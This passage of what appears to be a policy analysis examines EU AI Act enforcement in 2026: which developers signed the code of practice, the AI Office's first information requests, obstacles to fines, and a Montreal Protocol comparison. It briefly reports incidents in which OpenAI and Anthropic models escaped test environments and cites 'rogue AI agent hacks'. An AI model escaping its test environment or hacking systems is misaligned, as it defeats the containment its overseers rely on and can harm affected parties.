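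The timing also suggests that fear of fines played a limited role. Most of the large developers signed around the time the Act's duties began to apply, a year before the Commission could fine anyone. If the threat of a fine were decisive, some of the holdouts might have signed as August 2026 approached. But three days before the Commission could begin imposing fines, Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta had still not signed and that xAI's group had signed only the safety chapter. Their positions were the same in September.

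Signing may still have affected what companies did afterwards. Just before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety and transparency practices matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The AI Office can check this account, but it doesn't show that OpenAI changed any of those practices because of the code.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

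The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. One set covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

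The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Virkkunen told the news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026, *KI-Angriffe*). On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had escaped test environments. It asked how many there had been, which ones affected Europe and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

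Both companies that received these further questions had signed the code. But their models had also caused the best-known incidents, which a regulator would be expected to ask about first, so the questions don't prove that signatories get no benefit. Both had told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

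The Commission has not published a full list of the companies it questioned, so Meta may have been among them. In the cases made public so far, the Commission chose companies based on their conduct, such as a missing data summary or a serious incident, rather than on whether they had signed the code. This is sensible enforcement, but it gives companies little reason to think that signing will spare them from questions.

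By late November the Commission had not announced any fines under these rules, and campaigners were asking it to go beyond information requests. An open letter described by Uuk urged the EU to use evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary, and to build the capacity to check what companies report about themselves.

Several things make the threat of a fine less credible:

- The AI Office had only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to New York Times reporting summarized in Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. It was hiring, and KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* gives 38 as the number of additional staff.
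- The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it is unclear how far it covers an incident like the one at Hugging Face.
- The United States might retaliate. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports.

The Commission could hesitate to fine an American developer even when it had a good case, because the US government might retaliate and some of the benefits of a safer model would go to people outside Europe.

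### An exemption like Montreal's, with a law behind it

The Montreal Protocol also spared non-members from trade restrictions if they met its standard. But a country that neither joined nor complied had broken no treaty obligation, and members could only restrict its trade, whereas a developer that ignores both the code and the AI Act has broken the law. The EU therefore needs signatures less than the Montreal Protocol needed members. If Meta protects its weights and tests its models as carefully as the Act requires, its refusal to sign costs Europeans little except an easy way to compare it with other companies.

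This also changes how to interpret a refusal that brings no penalty. If the AI Office evaluates Meta's models, finds that the company complies and closes the matter, the system would have worked as intended, and other companies would learn that they can safely leave the code if they keep to the law. If the AI Office never looks, or finds a breach and does nothing, they would learn that the law is weak too. Outsiders could not tell these cases apart unless the Commission published its findings.

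Fining Meta for inadequate testing would show that the Act reaches companies that refuse the code. We would also need to see the Commission treat a signatory more leniently for a similar failure before concluding that refusing in itself leaves a company worse off. If Meta then signed, there would be a fairly good case that enforcement had persuaded it, particularly if the terms had not changed in the meantime.

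Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. That period ends in early February 2027. The AI Office must also review the code at least every two years, and signatories can choose whether to sign any updated version. If the Commission has enforced the Act by then, they would be more likely to sign a stricter code. Otherwise, the companies that signed reluctantly could follow Meta's example and prove compliance in their own way.
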